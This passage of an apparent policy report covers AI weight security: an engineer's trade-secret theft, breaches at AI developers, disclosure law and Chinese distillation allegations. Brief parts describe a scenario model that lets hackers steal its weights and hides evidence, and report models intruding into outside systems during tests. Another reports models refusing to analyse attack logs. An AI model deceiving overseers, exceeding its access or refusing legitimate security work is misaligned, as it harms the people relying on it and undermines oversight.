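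But these contacts look more like those of a founder seeking money and customers than those of a spy reporting to a handler. Ding had been looking for jobs through an ordinary recruiter. He and Rongshu's chairman sought $5 million to $8 million from private investors, and several prominent firms turned them down. A government that had ordered the theft would have had little reason to let its agent depend on venture capital, and even less to let him publicly describe his access to Google's technology.

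The lack of evidence for state direction is more significant because prosecutors had access to Ding's private records. Chhabria's *Order Granting in Part Motion to Suppress* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) excluded what Ding had told FBI agents, because they had not read him his rights, but allowed prosecutors to use the contents of his devices. They showed the jury messages with his business partner and employees. An intelligence officer could have used a channel that left no trace, but Ding was not careful. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

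Chhabria showed some suspicion of the government's motives early on, saying in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. But he let the espionage charges go to trial and upheld every theft conviction, so his suspicion is a weak reason to discount his later ruling, even for readers who share the government's view.

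Other prosecutions for economic espionage have ended in convictions. The Department of Justice's *Chinese Citizen Convicted Of Economic Espionage, Theft Of Trade Secrets, and Conspiracy* reports that another judge in northern California convicted Hao Zhang of stealing trade secrets from two American companies to benefit a body controlled by the Chinese government. In New York, a jury convicted Xiaoqing Zheng of conspiring to commit economic espionage, and the Second Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, upheld the conviction. Ding's acquittal therefore has more to do with the evidence against him than with the charge being impossible to prove.

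A better argument for blaming Beijing is that it does not need to order thefts. The indictment describes talent programmes as a way to pay people abroad for bringing knowledge and research to China. If such offers lead engineers to steal, the government benefits without choosing the target or meeting the thief. Many secrets may reach China this way. But Ding applied to a talent programme more than a year and a half after he began copying files, and the evidence does not show that he had the programme in mind when he started.

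Any such encouragement would fall short of state direction. The difference matters for security because a government operation can bring in skilled hackers and money, and may continue after one agent fails. Google faced an employee who copied data into a notes app and relied on the company's reputation to promote himself, and it mainly needed to check its own records to catch him.

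## Known breaches at AI developers, and whether a theft of weights would come to light

Google took 19 months and needed an outside tip to discover what Ding had copied. A developer might take as long to notice that someone had copied its weights, or might notice and not disclose it. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of weights, and none has been publicly confirmed in the year since. Hackers and employees have taken internal messages, executives' email and trade secrets, and two sets of weights have leaked from people the developers had allowed to have them.

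### Break-ins and leaks before 2026

In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work, and took details of how the company designed its AI systems. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. Executives told the staff at a meeting that April and informed the board, but did not tell the public or the FBI. The *New York Times* reported the break-in on July 4, 2024, about 15 months after the staff meeting.

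According to the newspaper, the executives kept quiet because the hacker had taken nothing that belonged to customers or partners, and because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They may have been right, but they did not call the FBI, whose investigation would have been the most likely to find out whether a government was involved. Aschenbrenner sent the board his memo criticising OpenAI's security after this break-in.

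The hacker took ideas rather than weights, and nobody has publicly linked the break-in to a state. The case is still an important precedent because a leading developer lost secrets and kept the loss from outsiders for more than a year.

The clearest case of a state breaking into a company that held frontier models is Russia's breach of Microsoft, which ran OpenAI's models in its data centers. In late November 2023, hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service tried common passwords on Microsoft accounts until they got into an old test account. From there they reached the email of some senior executives and of staff in the security and legal teams. They seem to have been looking for what Microsoft knew about them. Microsoft detected the intrusion on January 12, 2024, and announced it a week later.

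In that announcement, Microsoft said it had no evidence that the hackers had reached source code or AI systems. In March it reported that they had used information from the stolen emails to get into some of its source code repositories. It did not revise its statement about AI systems. But a victim's early statement covers only what investigators have found so far, so other companies' assurances that intruders did not touch the weights deserve the same caution.

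Model weights have leaked publicly twice, and a state was not responsible either time. Meta released its LLaMA models in February 2023 to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted the files on the message board 4chan, and the copies spread too widely for Meta to recall them. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a strong model called miqu to Hugging Face. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of an unpublished model from Mistral. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an older model. The leaked copy was compressed and contained a watermark, a hidden pattern that helps the owner recognise it.

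Both leaks came from copies that the developers had handed out, so they provide little evidence about whether a state could break into a developer's own systems.

### Insiders, testers and suspected spies in 2026

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television at the company's San Francisco headquarters, in a room executives used for leadership meetings and for briefing government officials. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) cites the criminal complaint as saying that someone had installed the recorder about two days earlier and hidden it in toilet paper, and that the recordings were encrypted. On October 9 the authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025. He is presumed innocent.

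Prosecutors later told the court that a member of the Saudi royal family had been in frequent contact with Alfozan and had repeatedly tried to recruit him for a Saudi AI initiative. According to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026), he allegedly answered that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested. He had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for October 12. After the arrest, his wife left on a flight that a Saudi military official had allegedly paid for.

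If the allegations are true, an insider with close contacts in a foreign government bugged one of the most sensitive rooms at a frontier developer. The allegations would not show that the government asked for the recording, since the messages ABC News describes are about a job and a move home. OpenAI said it had no indications that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. A recorder cannot copy a weight file, but it is well suited to capturing algorithmic secrets.

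The public heard about the recorder on October 13, when the court unsealed the charge. OpenAI's staff had found the recorder 13 days earlier. This time OpenAI had called the FBI, and the arrest that followed would have been hard to keep secret.

Anthropic's best-documented breach of 2026 was an authorised test. Cathedral, a security start-up founded by four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, used AI agents to look for weaknesses under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that the agents got into the company's sales, personnel and IT systems through ordinary business software from outside suppliers, and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about advanced models. Anthropic said the agents did not reach customer conversations, source code or weights.

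Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software, according to *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a summary of *Washington Post* reporting published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The failure is mildly reassuring about the security of the weights, although a start-up working for a few days is a far weaker opponent than an intelligence service working for a year. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the *Post* and considered them significant. He thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

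Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the importance of its findings and not fully following the programme's rules. It also said its monitoring had flagged "some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. The word "some" suggests the monitoring missed the rest. Anthropic told federal officials about the test and saw no sign that anyone else had used the same flaws. A state that had found the flaws first could have read the same kind of internal discussion that the hacker took from OpenAI in 2023.

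Spies may also target AI developers' suppliers, but the head of a chip company would be a better source on chips and customers' plans than on the weights of other companies' models.

The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California has announced the indictment of three engineers in a case that resembles Ding's (*Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*). They are accused of conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other companies, and allegedly moved confidential data to unauthorised locations, including Iran.

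### Developers hire from the intelligence agencies

AI companies have responded by recruiting former intelligence and counterintelligence staff. On November 24, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had hired from the CIA, and that Anthropic had recruited from US intelligence for "internal risk" jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. The companies have also restricted physical access, according to a summary of the same report in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices, and at Meta even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab.

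Ma cites hiring figures that Reuters compiled from Revelio Labs' workforce data. Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November. OpenAI hired nine in 2025 and 22 in 2026, and Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. Most of the jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year. Part of the increase in hiring probably reflects the companies' growth.

A company may hire such people because it has caught a spy, because it expects to, or because customers and investors want to see that it takes the risk seriously. We can't tell which from the numbers alone. Anthropic told investors in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, that it had already been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. Companies can face legal liability for misleading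 statements in such filings, so this is good evidence that people have tried to get jobs there under false identities. It is weaker evidence that they wanted the weights, because North Koreans have taken many jobs at American technology companies under false names, often mainly to earn money for their government.

The new staff should make a theft more likely to be noticed. Ding's trick of having an intern scan his badge would be harder to repeat at a company where someone's job is to look for such deception. But the new staff may not make a theft much more likely to become public, because people with careers in intelligence are used to handling such matters quietly.

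### How a theft would come to light

A developer is most likely to detect a theft of weights while they are leaving its network, though a slow transfer can look much like other traffic. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found that 57 percent of the organisations whose breaches it investigated in 2024 first learned of the breach from outsiders, including criminals demanding a ransom. Victims of espionage are probably less likely to find out, because spies do not demand ransoms.

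Anthropic's models accidentally entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests, and two of the three did not know until Anthropic told them, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the company later found a fourth case.

A victim that notices an intruder may still not know who it is. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI reportedly took ten days to tell Hugging Face that they were responsible. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (James, 2026) adds that Anthropic's models refused to analyse the attack logs, so Hugging Face used a Chinese model, GLM 5.2. A foreign intelligence service would not come forward as OpenAI did, and a victim might need months to gather enough evidence to name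 the service responsible.

Sometimes a theft comes to light only because the thief uses what they took. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a signing key stolen from Microsoft to forge login credentials and read the email of American officials. That June the State Department noticed unusual access to its mailboxes in extra logs it paid for, and alerted Microsoft. In 2024 a federal review board reported that Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

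Someone who steals weights can avoid this mistake by running the model on their own chips. A stolen key works only on the victim's systems, where its use may leave a record.

A thief who published a stolen model or sold access to it would run a greater risk of discovery than one who kept it private, as an intelligence service could. The public learned of both the LLaMA and the Mistral leaks within days because someone put the files online. A company that released a stolen model under its own name would probably train it further first, but a watermark or similarities to the original weights might still reveal the theft.

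A friendly government might discover a theft of weights before the victim does. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), which examines how well the US government could detect and respond to AI threats, includes a scenario in which a state steals the weights of a very powerful model from an American developer. Intelligence agencies could learn of such a theft from intercepted messages or from a source in the foreign government. In the Nvidia case, according to Ma, US intelligence had raised alarms about Huang's relationship before the public knew of it. Announcing a theft, however, may reveal an agency's sources or methods.

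This conflict helped keep part of the Soviet theft of American atomic bomb research secret for fifty years. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American bomb, gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. American codebreakers later found evidence against Fuchs in Soviet cables, and he confessed in January 1950. By then the Soviet Union had tested a bomb of the same design.

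Another physicist on the project, Theodore Hall, began passing secrets to the Soviet Union in 1944. The FBI identified Hall from the same cables by 1950 but never brought charges, in part because a trial could have revealed that the United States was reading Soviet messages. The public learned of Hall's role only after the government released the cables in 1995, about 45 years after the FBI identified him.

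Hackers working for China stole data on the C-17, a military transport aircraft, in a case that more closely resembles a theft of model weights. They got into Boeing's network in early 2010 and later told their superiors they had taken 630,000 files, or 65 gigabytes, which is about 4 percent of the size of Kimi K3's weight file. The public learned of the operation in July 2014, after the arrest in Canada of Su Bin, a Chinese businessman who had told the hackers which people and files to target. Su pleaded guilty in 2016. The gap between theft and exposure was again more than four years.

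These delays may not be typical. The known cases exclude thefts that are still secret, so the true average is longer than they suggest. But delays may be shorter now, because companies keep far better logs than Boeing did in 2010 and AI developers have trouble keeping secrets from the press. Insiders told the *New York Times* about the 2023 break-in at OpenAI, and in December 2026 people familiar with confidential security reviews described them to the *Financial Times*. If dozens of employees knew that a state had taken their company's weights, one of them would probably tell a reporter within a year or two, but the secret could last much longer if only a few executives and officials knew.

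### What a developer would have to disclose

A developer that discovers a theft cannot always legally keep it secret. Most American breach laws protect personal information, so they do not apply to model weights, but four newer sets of rules might. The table assumes that a state has copied a frontier model's weights and that nobody has yet been hurt.

| Rules | Who must be told | Deadline | Does the theft count? | Would the public hear? |
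|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | No | No |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | The European Commission's AI Office | 5 days after becoming aware | Probably | No |
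| US securities rules, for listed companies | Investors, through a public filing | 4 business days after judging the incident material | Yes, if material | Yes, possibly late and in vague terms |

The first item in SB 53's list of "critical safety incidents" covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration (removal from the developer's systems), only if this "results in death or bodily injury". A theft by a spy agency that used the model to write software or break codes would not meet that condition. Even if someone later used the model in an attack that killed people, the developer would not know it had anything to report until it learned that the attackers had used its weights.

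The law sets a shorter, 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but only if they qualify as critical safety incidents. Another clause, which might apply to an unusual theft, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. In Veld's scenario, Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers take its weights and hides the evidence. OpenBrain would probably have to report the model's deception if it found out, but it would not have to report the same theft if the hackers had acted alone.

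Even if a theft had to be reported, Californians might not hear about it, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary from 2027, but it must anonymise and combine the information. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, and it forbids materially false statements about how they carry out those plans. A developer could therefore face less legal risk by saying nothing publicly about a theft than by claiming afterwards that its defences had worked.

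New York's legislature originally passed a broader rule. Its RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, required developers to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if the theft gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A developer could have disputed whether a theft met that condition, but a hostile state's theft of a model with dangerous abilities would probably have met it. Later amendments brought the act close to California's law, including the requirement of death or injury. The act still has a stricter deadline, 72 hours instead of 15 days, but the deadline applies only to thefts that meet the definition of a reportable incident.

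The EU code of practice comes closest to requiring a report of a quiet theft. It gives signatories five days to tell the AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach, including "(self-)exfiltration of model weights". The brackets suggest that the drafters meant to cover both a model that copies itself out and a person who copies it. But the clause belongs to a list of harms that a model's involvement has led to, so a developer's lawyers could argue that a thief, not the model, caused the breach. The EU's AI Act, which the code is meant to help companies follow, defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, disrupted infrastructure or serious harm to property, and does not mention weights.

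The code also doesn't cover every developer, because signing is voluntary and Meta refused. The AI Act applies to models that companies place on the European market, so a developer might argue that it need not report the theft of a model it had used only internally. Agent-2, the model stolen in the AI 2027 scenario, is one such model. When the AI Office receives a report, it has to protect confidential business information, and the code does not require anyone to inform the public.

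Only the securities rules are meant to inform the public. Since December 2023, the SEC has required listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Companies may not unreasonably delay that decision. The definition of an incident covers unauthorised events on a company's information systems that endanger the confidentiality of the information on them. It would include copying of weights from a server by a foreign hacker or by an employee without permission, but probably not a recorder hidden behind a television.

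Whether a theft is material depends on the company. Anthropic would struggle to argue that investors would not care about the theft of its best model, since it sells little besides access to its models. Google or Microsoft could more plausibly argue this because they have many other businesses. Microsoft disclosed the Russian intrusion in January 2024 but said it had not had a material impact on operations. A company that decided a theft was immaterial would not have to file.

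The filing might also not make clear what was taken. A company has to describe the nature, scope and timing of an incident and its likely effects, but it can leave out technical details that would hinder its response. "An unauthorised party acquired certain proprietary information" could refer to a frontier model or to sales plans. Reporters would press for details, especially if the share price fell sharply.

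The government can also postpone the filing. If the US attorney general determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, the company can wait 30 days, then another 30, and in extraordinary cases 60 more. The SEC can allow further delay. A theft by a foreign intelligence service is an obvious candidate for postponement, because investigators may want to watch the thieves without alerting them.

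Suppose a listed American developer that has signed the EU code discovers on March 1, 2027, that a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of its best public model the previous October. Nobody has been hurt, so it owes no report to California or New York. It should tell the AI Office by March 6. If it concludes on March 8 that the theft is material, it must tell investors by March 12, about five months after the theft. If the attorney general granted all three extensions, it could wait until July 10. If the developer were privately owned, the securities rules would not require it to tell the public.

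Even if all of these rules had been in force, none would clearly have forced OpenAI to reveal its 2023 break-in, because the hacker took no weights and injured nobody, and OpenAI was a private company. Anthropic became subject to the SEC's rules when it listed its shares in November 2026. A company that sells shares to the public also risks lawsuits if it describes a danger as hypothetical when it has already happened. Anthropic disclosed no theft of weights in its filing, which is some evidence that it did not know of a material one, but no evidence about any theft it had failed to detect.

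## Copying models through their outputs: the distillation allegations

American companies and agencies have accused eight Chinese firms of acquiring the abilities of American models without taking the weights. The firms allegedly collected millions of the models' answers and trained their own models on them, a practice called distillation. OpenAI made the first prominent accusation in January 2025, and by September 2026 three US security agencies had also made accusations. People who predicted a theft of weights feared it largely because it would give China abilities that American companies had paid to develop. If the allegations are true, China has gained some of those abilities through distillation.

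### How one model learns from another

Engineers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. The student can usually write and reason to some extent before distillation, because its developer has trained it on ordinary text.

The developer chooses prompts that exercise the skill it wants, such as programming problems, and sends them to the teacher. It stores the answers, along with the teacher's reasoning if it can get it, and then filters them. A computer can run each program and discard the ones that fail, or check maths answers against known solutions. A person or another model can judge the rest. The developer then trains the student on the answers that pass.

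This training works much like the original training on text. For each token in a stored answer, the student assigns a probability, p, to the token the teacher wrote. The error is −ln p, and training adjusts the student's weights to reduce it. Raising p from 20 to 60 percent, for example, cuts the error from 1.6 to 0.5. After millions of tokens, the student is more likely to take the steps the teacher would take.

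A developer that distills its own model can see the probability the teacher assigned to each possible token, so the student learns which alternatives came close. Outsiders usually see only the text the teacher produced, which makes its reasoning especially valuable to them. The answer to a hard problem may be a single number, which teaches a student almost nothing about the next problem, while the reasoning may run to thousands of tokens. This is partly why American developers hide or summarise much of their models' reasoning.

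Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found many open descriptions of the practice. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, includes one small example. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They assembled 10,750 bilingual examples and used them to train Qwen2.5-72B, a model from China's Alibaba. They could reuse the examples without paying for another query.

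In reinforcement learning, a teacher model can also improve a student model by grading its answers well, without writing any answers itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek used Claude in this way.

### What the student gains and what it lacks

DeepSeek itself published one of the clearest measurements of what distillation can do. In its January 2025 paper on R1, it trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The trained model solved 73 percent of the problems from a hard American maths competition, compared with 80 percent for R1, which has about 20 times as many parameters. When DeepSeek trained the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning without examples from R1, it solved 47 percent.

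Maths suits distillation because a computer can check the answers. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation could also significantly improve coding, data analysis, logical reasoning and agentic work (tasks a model carries out over many steps with tools). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds that a distilled model can help achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even if the collected exchanges hardly mention those subjects. Anthropic gives no figures for these gains.

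The teacher's safeguards do not carry over in the same way. A student that learns from Claude's answers to programming problems is trained on few refusals, and its developer decides what it should refuse. The student also misses much of what the prompts did not cover. According to AsiaOne, distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too much could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

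Distillation does not reconstruct the teacher's weights, because very different sets of weights can produce similar text. The Shanghai researchers started with Qwen's 72 billion weights and ended with another set of Qwen weights. They could not have worked out o1's weights from 5,000 answers.

Someone who stole the weight file would have all of the model's abilities, including those nobody had thought to test, while a distiller gets an imperfect version of the abilities its queries covered. The distiller also has to start collecting outputs again when a better model appears. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during a distillation campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

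A distiller also needs a model it can query. As of September 2026, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. A thief inside the company's network could have taken the weights of either one as easily as those of any other model.

### The allegations up to July 2026

In late January 2025, two days after R1 shook the stock market, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, but it published no figures. A year later it repeated the accusation in a letter to a House committee, describing "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models" from OpenAI and other American companies, as Defense One (2026) reports.

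Anthropic gave the first detailed numbers on February 23, 2026, when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, mostly aimed at coding and tool use. Moonshot accounted for over 3.4 million, which also covered data analysis and computer vision. DeepSeek had only about 150,000, but they included requests for step-by-step reasoning and for inoffensive answers to questions that China censors. Google cited a smaller case of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

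On April 22 a US House committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would create a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The next day Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, issued a memo accusing foreign entities, "principally based in China", of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation campaigns. He wrote that these entities could release products that seemed comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, ASIS International reports. The memo named no company, but a State Department cable to American diplomats named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar.

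In June, Anthropic sent two senators a letter accusing Alibaba of distilling its models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* gives the alleged total as 28.8 million exchanges between April and June. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, and the Trump administration said that it was also made through distillation.

### The September advisory and Anthropic's seven labs

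In a joint advisory on September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as saying that the campaigns "form the core" of the companies' AI development strategy.

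SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) summarises the charges against each firm. Moonshot allegedly trained Kimi K3 on answers from Claude Fable 5, and its predecessor K2 on answers from GPT-4o. Alibaba allegedly wanted to make its Qwen models better at customer service and agentic work, while StepFun wanted to improve coding and agentic skills. MiniMax allegedly targeted Claude and Gemini for its M2 model. Z.AI allegedly took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop its models' reasoning.

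Two days later Anthropic published new figures for seven labs based in China, leaving out StepFun and adding the phone maker Xiaomi and the AI company SenseTime. Zhipu is the Chinese name of Z.AI.

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Accounts mentioned | What the lab allegedly wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | over 3,500 at the peak | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
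| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day episode | Reasoning, and answers to its own customers |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | no figure | Reasoning, and answers to its own customers |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day episode | Reasoning, help with training, hacking skills |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | Better training data from its users' sessions |
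| SenseTime | no figure | no figure | no figure | Transcripts bought from data vendors |
| MiniMax | no figure | no figure | no figure | Exchanges collected through a shell company |

The five totals add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February figure. The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor way to rank the labs. Moonshot's total is larger than DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than three times Moonshot's rate.

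The most surprising charge is that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly sent some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own models'. If so, some tests run through those companies' online services may have measured Claude instead. Testers can avoid this problem with K3 by running the published weights.

Limits on outgoing data help protect weights, but they cannot prevent this kind of copying because the model's answers are what the company sells. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens of output, Anthropic's servers sent out about 600 gigabytes of text in the normal course of business, almost two-fifths of the size of K3's weight file.

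### How far outsiders can check the accusations

Anthropic based its February attributions on network addresses, details attached to the requests, and in some cases confirmation from other companies. It says it traced accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. That would be strong evidence, but Anthropic has not published the underlying records, so outsiders have to trust its account.

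A company that sells access to a model can see customers' questions and the model's answers, but normally not what customers do with those answers. Anthropic could sometimes see more. It says SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor training runs, and that Alibaba used Claude to develop its training infrastructure. This makes it more believable that Anthropic knew the answers were being used for training, though it still could not see how much they improved the finished models.

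The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much training data a lab obtained. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu, and said most of them served to clean up material Zhipu had already collected. Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of the exchanges it passed on for customers. The figures for Alibaba are hard to reconcile. The June letter reported 28.8 million exchanges from April to June, while the September report gave 151 million from May to July. Alibaba may have greatly increased its use of Claude in the summer, or Anthropic may have linked more accounts to Alibaba.

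The advisory lends the allegations the authority of three agencies, but it draws partly on the companies' own claims. It repeats Anthropic's February report that MiniMax changed its target within 24 hours, and it cites industry disclosures about networks of fraudulent accounts. The agencies may also have intelligence of their own that they cannot publish.

Some of the advisory's details are doubtful as SecureWorld presents them. The list of models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled for V3 and R1 includes Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before any of those three models came out, so they could have contributed only to later versions. Of the listed models, only the GPT-4 variants were available early enough to have been used for the original V3 and R1.

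The agencies used the allegation to challenge DeepSeek's best-known figure, the $5.6 million it reported spending to train V3. They called the figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. It is misleading as a total, but DeepSeek had stated in its paper that the amount covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments.

The agencies said Moonshot had used Claude Fable 5 to train K3, the Chinese model that came closest to the frontier, but Anthropic's published account does not support this. Anthropic, which runs Fable, reported only one distillation case involving Fable or the more powerful Mythos models, which was Zhipu's unsuccessful attempt to extract hacking skills. The agencies may know something that Anthropic did not publish.

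Both accusers also have an interest in the matter. Anthropic has long supported limits on chip exports to China, and it argued in February that distillation strengthens the case for them. If Chinese companies depend on American models, their progress does not prove that the limits have failed. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asked how well a frontier company could defend its lead against China. A company preparing to sell shares may want to blame cheating for its rivals' success, but it also has a reason not to tell investors that others can copy its product. The government published the advisory while it was pressing China over technology and considering sanctions.

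The Reuters review is valuable because it relies on what Chinese organisations wrote themselves. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. This confirms that people at one of the accused companies trained models on the outputs of American models, though it does not confirm the alleged fraudulent accounts or millions of exchanges.

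The combined evidence makes it very likely that several of these firms carried out extensive distillation. The exact totals and the links between particular American and Chinese models are less certain.

### How China and the companies replied

None of the six firms in the advisory responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Moonshot had earlier denied that distillation produced K3 and credited its own advances, AskFuzz reports. DeepSeek's researchers told reviewers of their 2025 *Nature* paper on R1 that the model had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that V3, the model R1 was built on, had trained on web pages that might contain answers from OpenAI's models. Their denial does not rule out other distillation of American models, and it does not cover anything DeepSeek did in 2026.

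The Chinese government has denied the accusations and defended the practice. In April its embassy in Washington called the accusations "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. After the dispute over K3, China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but argued that distillation was widespread in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). After the September advisory, a ministry spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique, accused the United States of double standards, and promised countermeasures if it acted against Chinese firms (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

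The ministry is right that distillation is ordinary. American developers routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones, and the spokesperson said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. But a developer that publishes its weights invites others to use them. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and both Anthropic and OpenAI restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors.

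Breaking those terms is not necessarily a crime. AsiaOne says that distillation is not illegal, and US officials told Chinese regulators only that some of the activity could amount to intellectual property theft. But using the stolen payment cards and login details that Anthropic describes is fraud, whatever the user does with the answers.

Anthropic's record makes its complaint less sympathetic. In 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Fortune (2026) treats the line between wrongdoing and standard industry practice as unsettled. But Anthropic's conduct has little bearing on whether Alibaba distilled Claude.

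### How much of China's progress distillation explains

Estimates of how much distillation has helped Chinese developers differ widely, and most come from people with a stake in the answer. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic wrote that the advances depended "in significant part" on American models. Just Security concluded more cautiously that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone".

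None of these sources gives a percentage, and one would be hard to calculate because a researcher would need to train the same model with and without the American answers, then repeat the training that follows. DeepSeek's experiment with Qwen shows that a teacher model can greatly improve a small model's performance on maths problems, but it does not show how much Claude contributed to a much larger model such as K3, whose developer also had its own data and training methods.

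K3's lead over Claude Opus 4.8 on one benchmark suggests that Moonshot did more than imitate. A model trained only to imitate another usually remains somewhat weaker, although it can surpass that model if it learns from several models or is also trained with reinforcement learning. This argument is weaker if Moonshot had access to Fable's answers, as the agencies say.

ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rival models in 2023 and accepted slower progress (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). Neither the September advisory nor Anthropic's list of seven labs includes ByteDance. If the ban slowed the company down, distillation was valuable to its competitors. But ByteDance is also much richer than Moonshot, so comparing their models cannot isolate the effect of distillation.

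Alexander put the gap between the best closed and open models at a steady six months or so. This is compatible with distillation having begun to transform Chinese development in late 2024, though one might expect that to have shrunk the gap sharply. American spending on chips was growing quickly and export controls were holding China back, so the gap might have widened without distillation.

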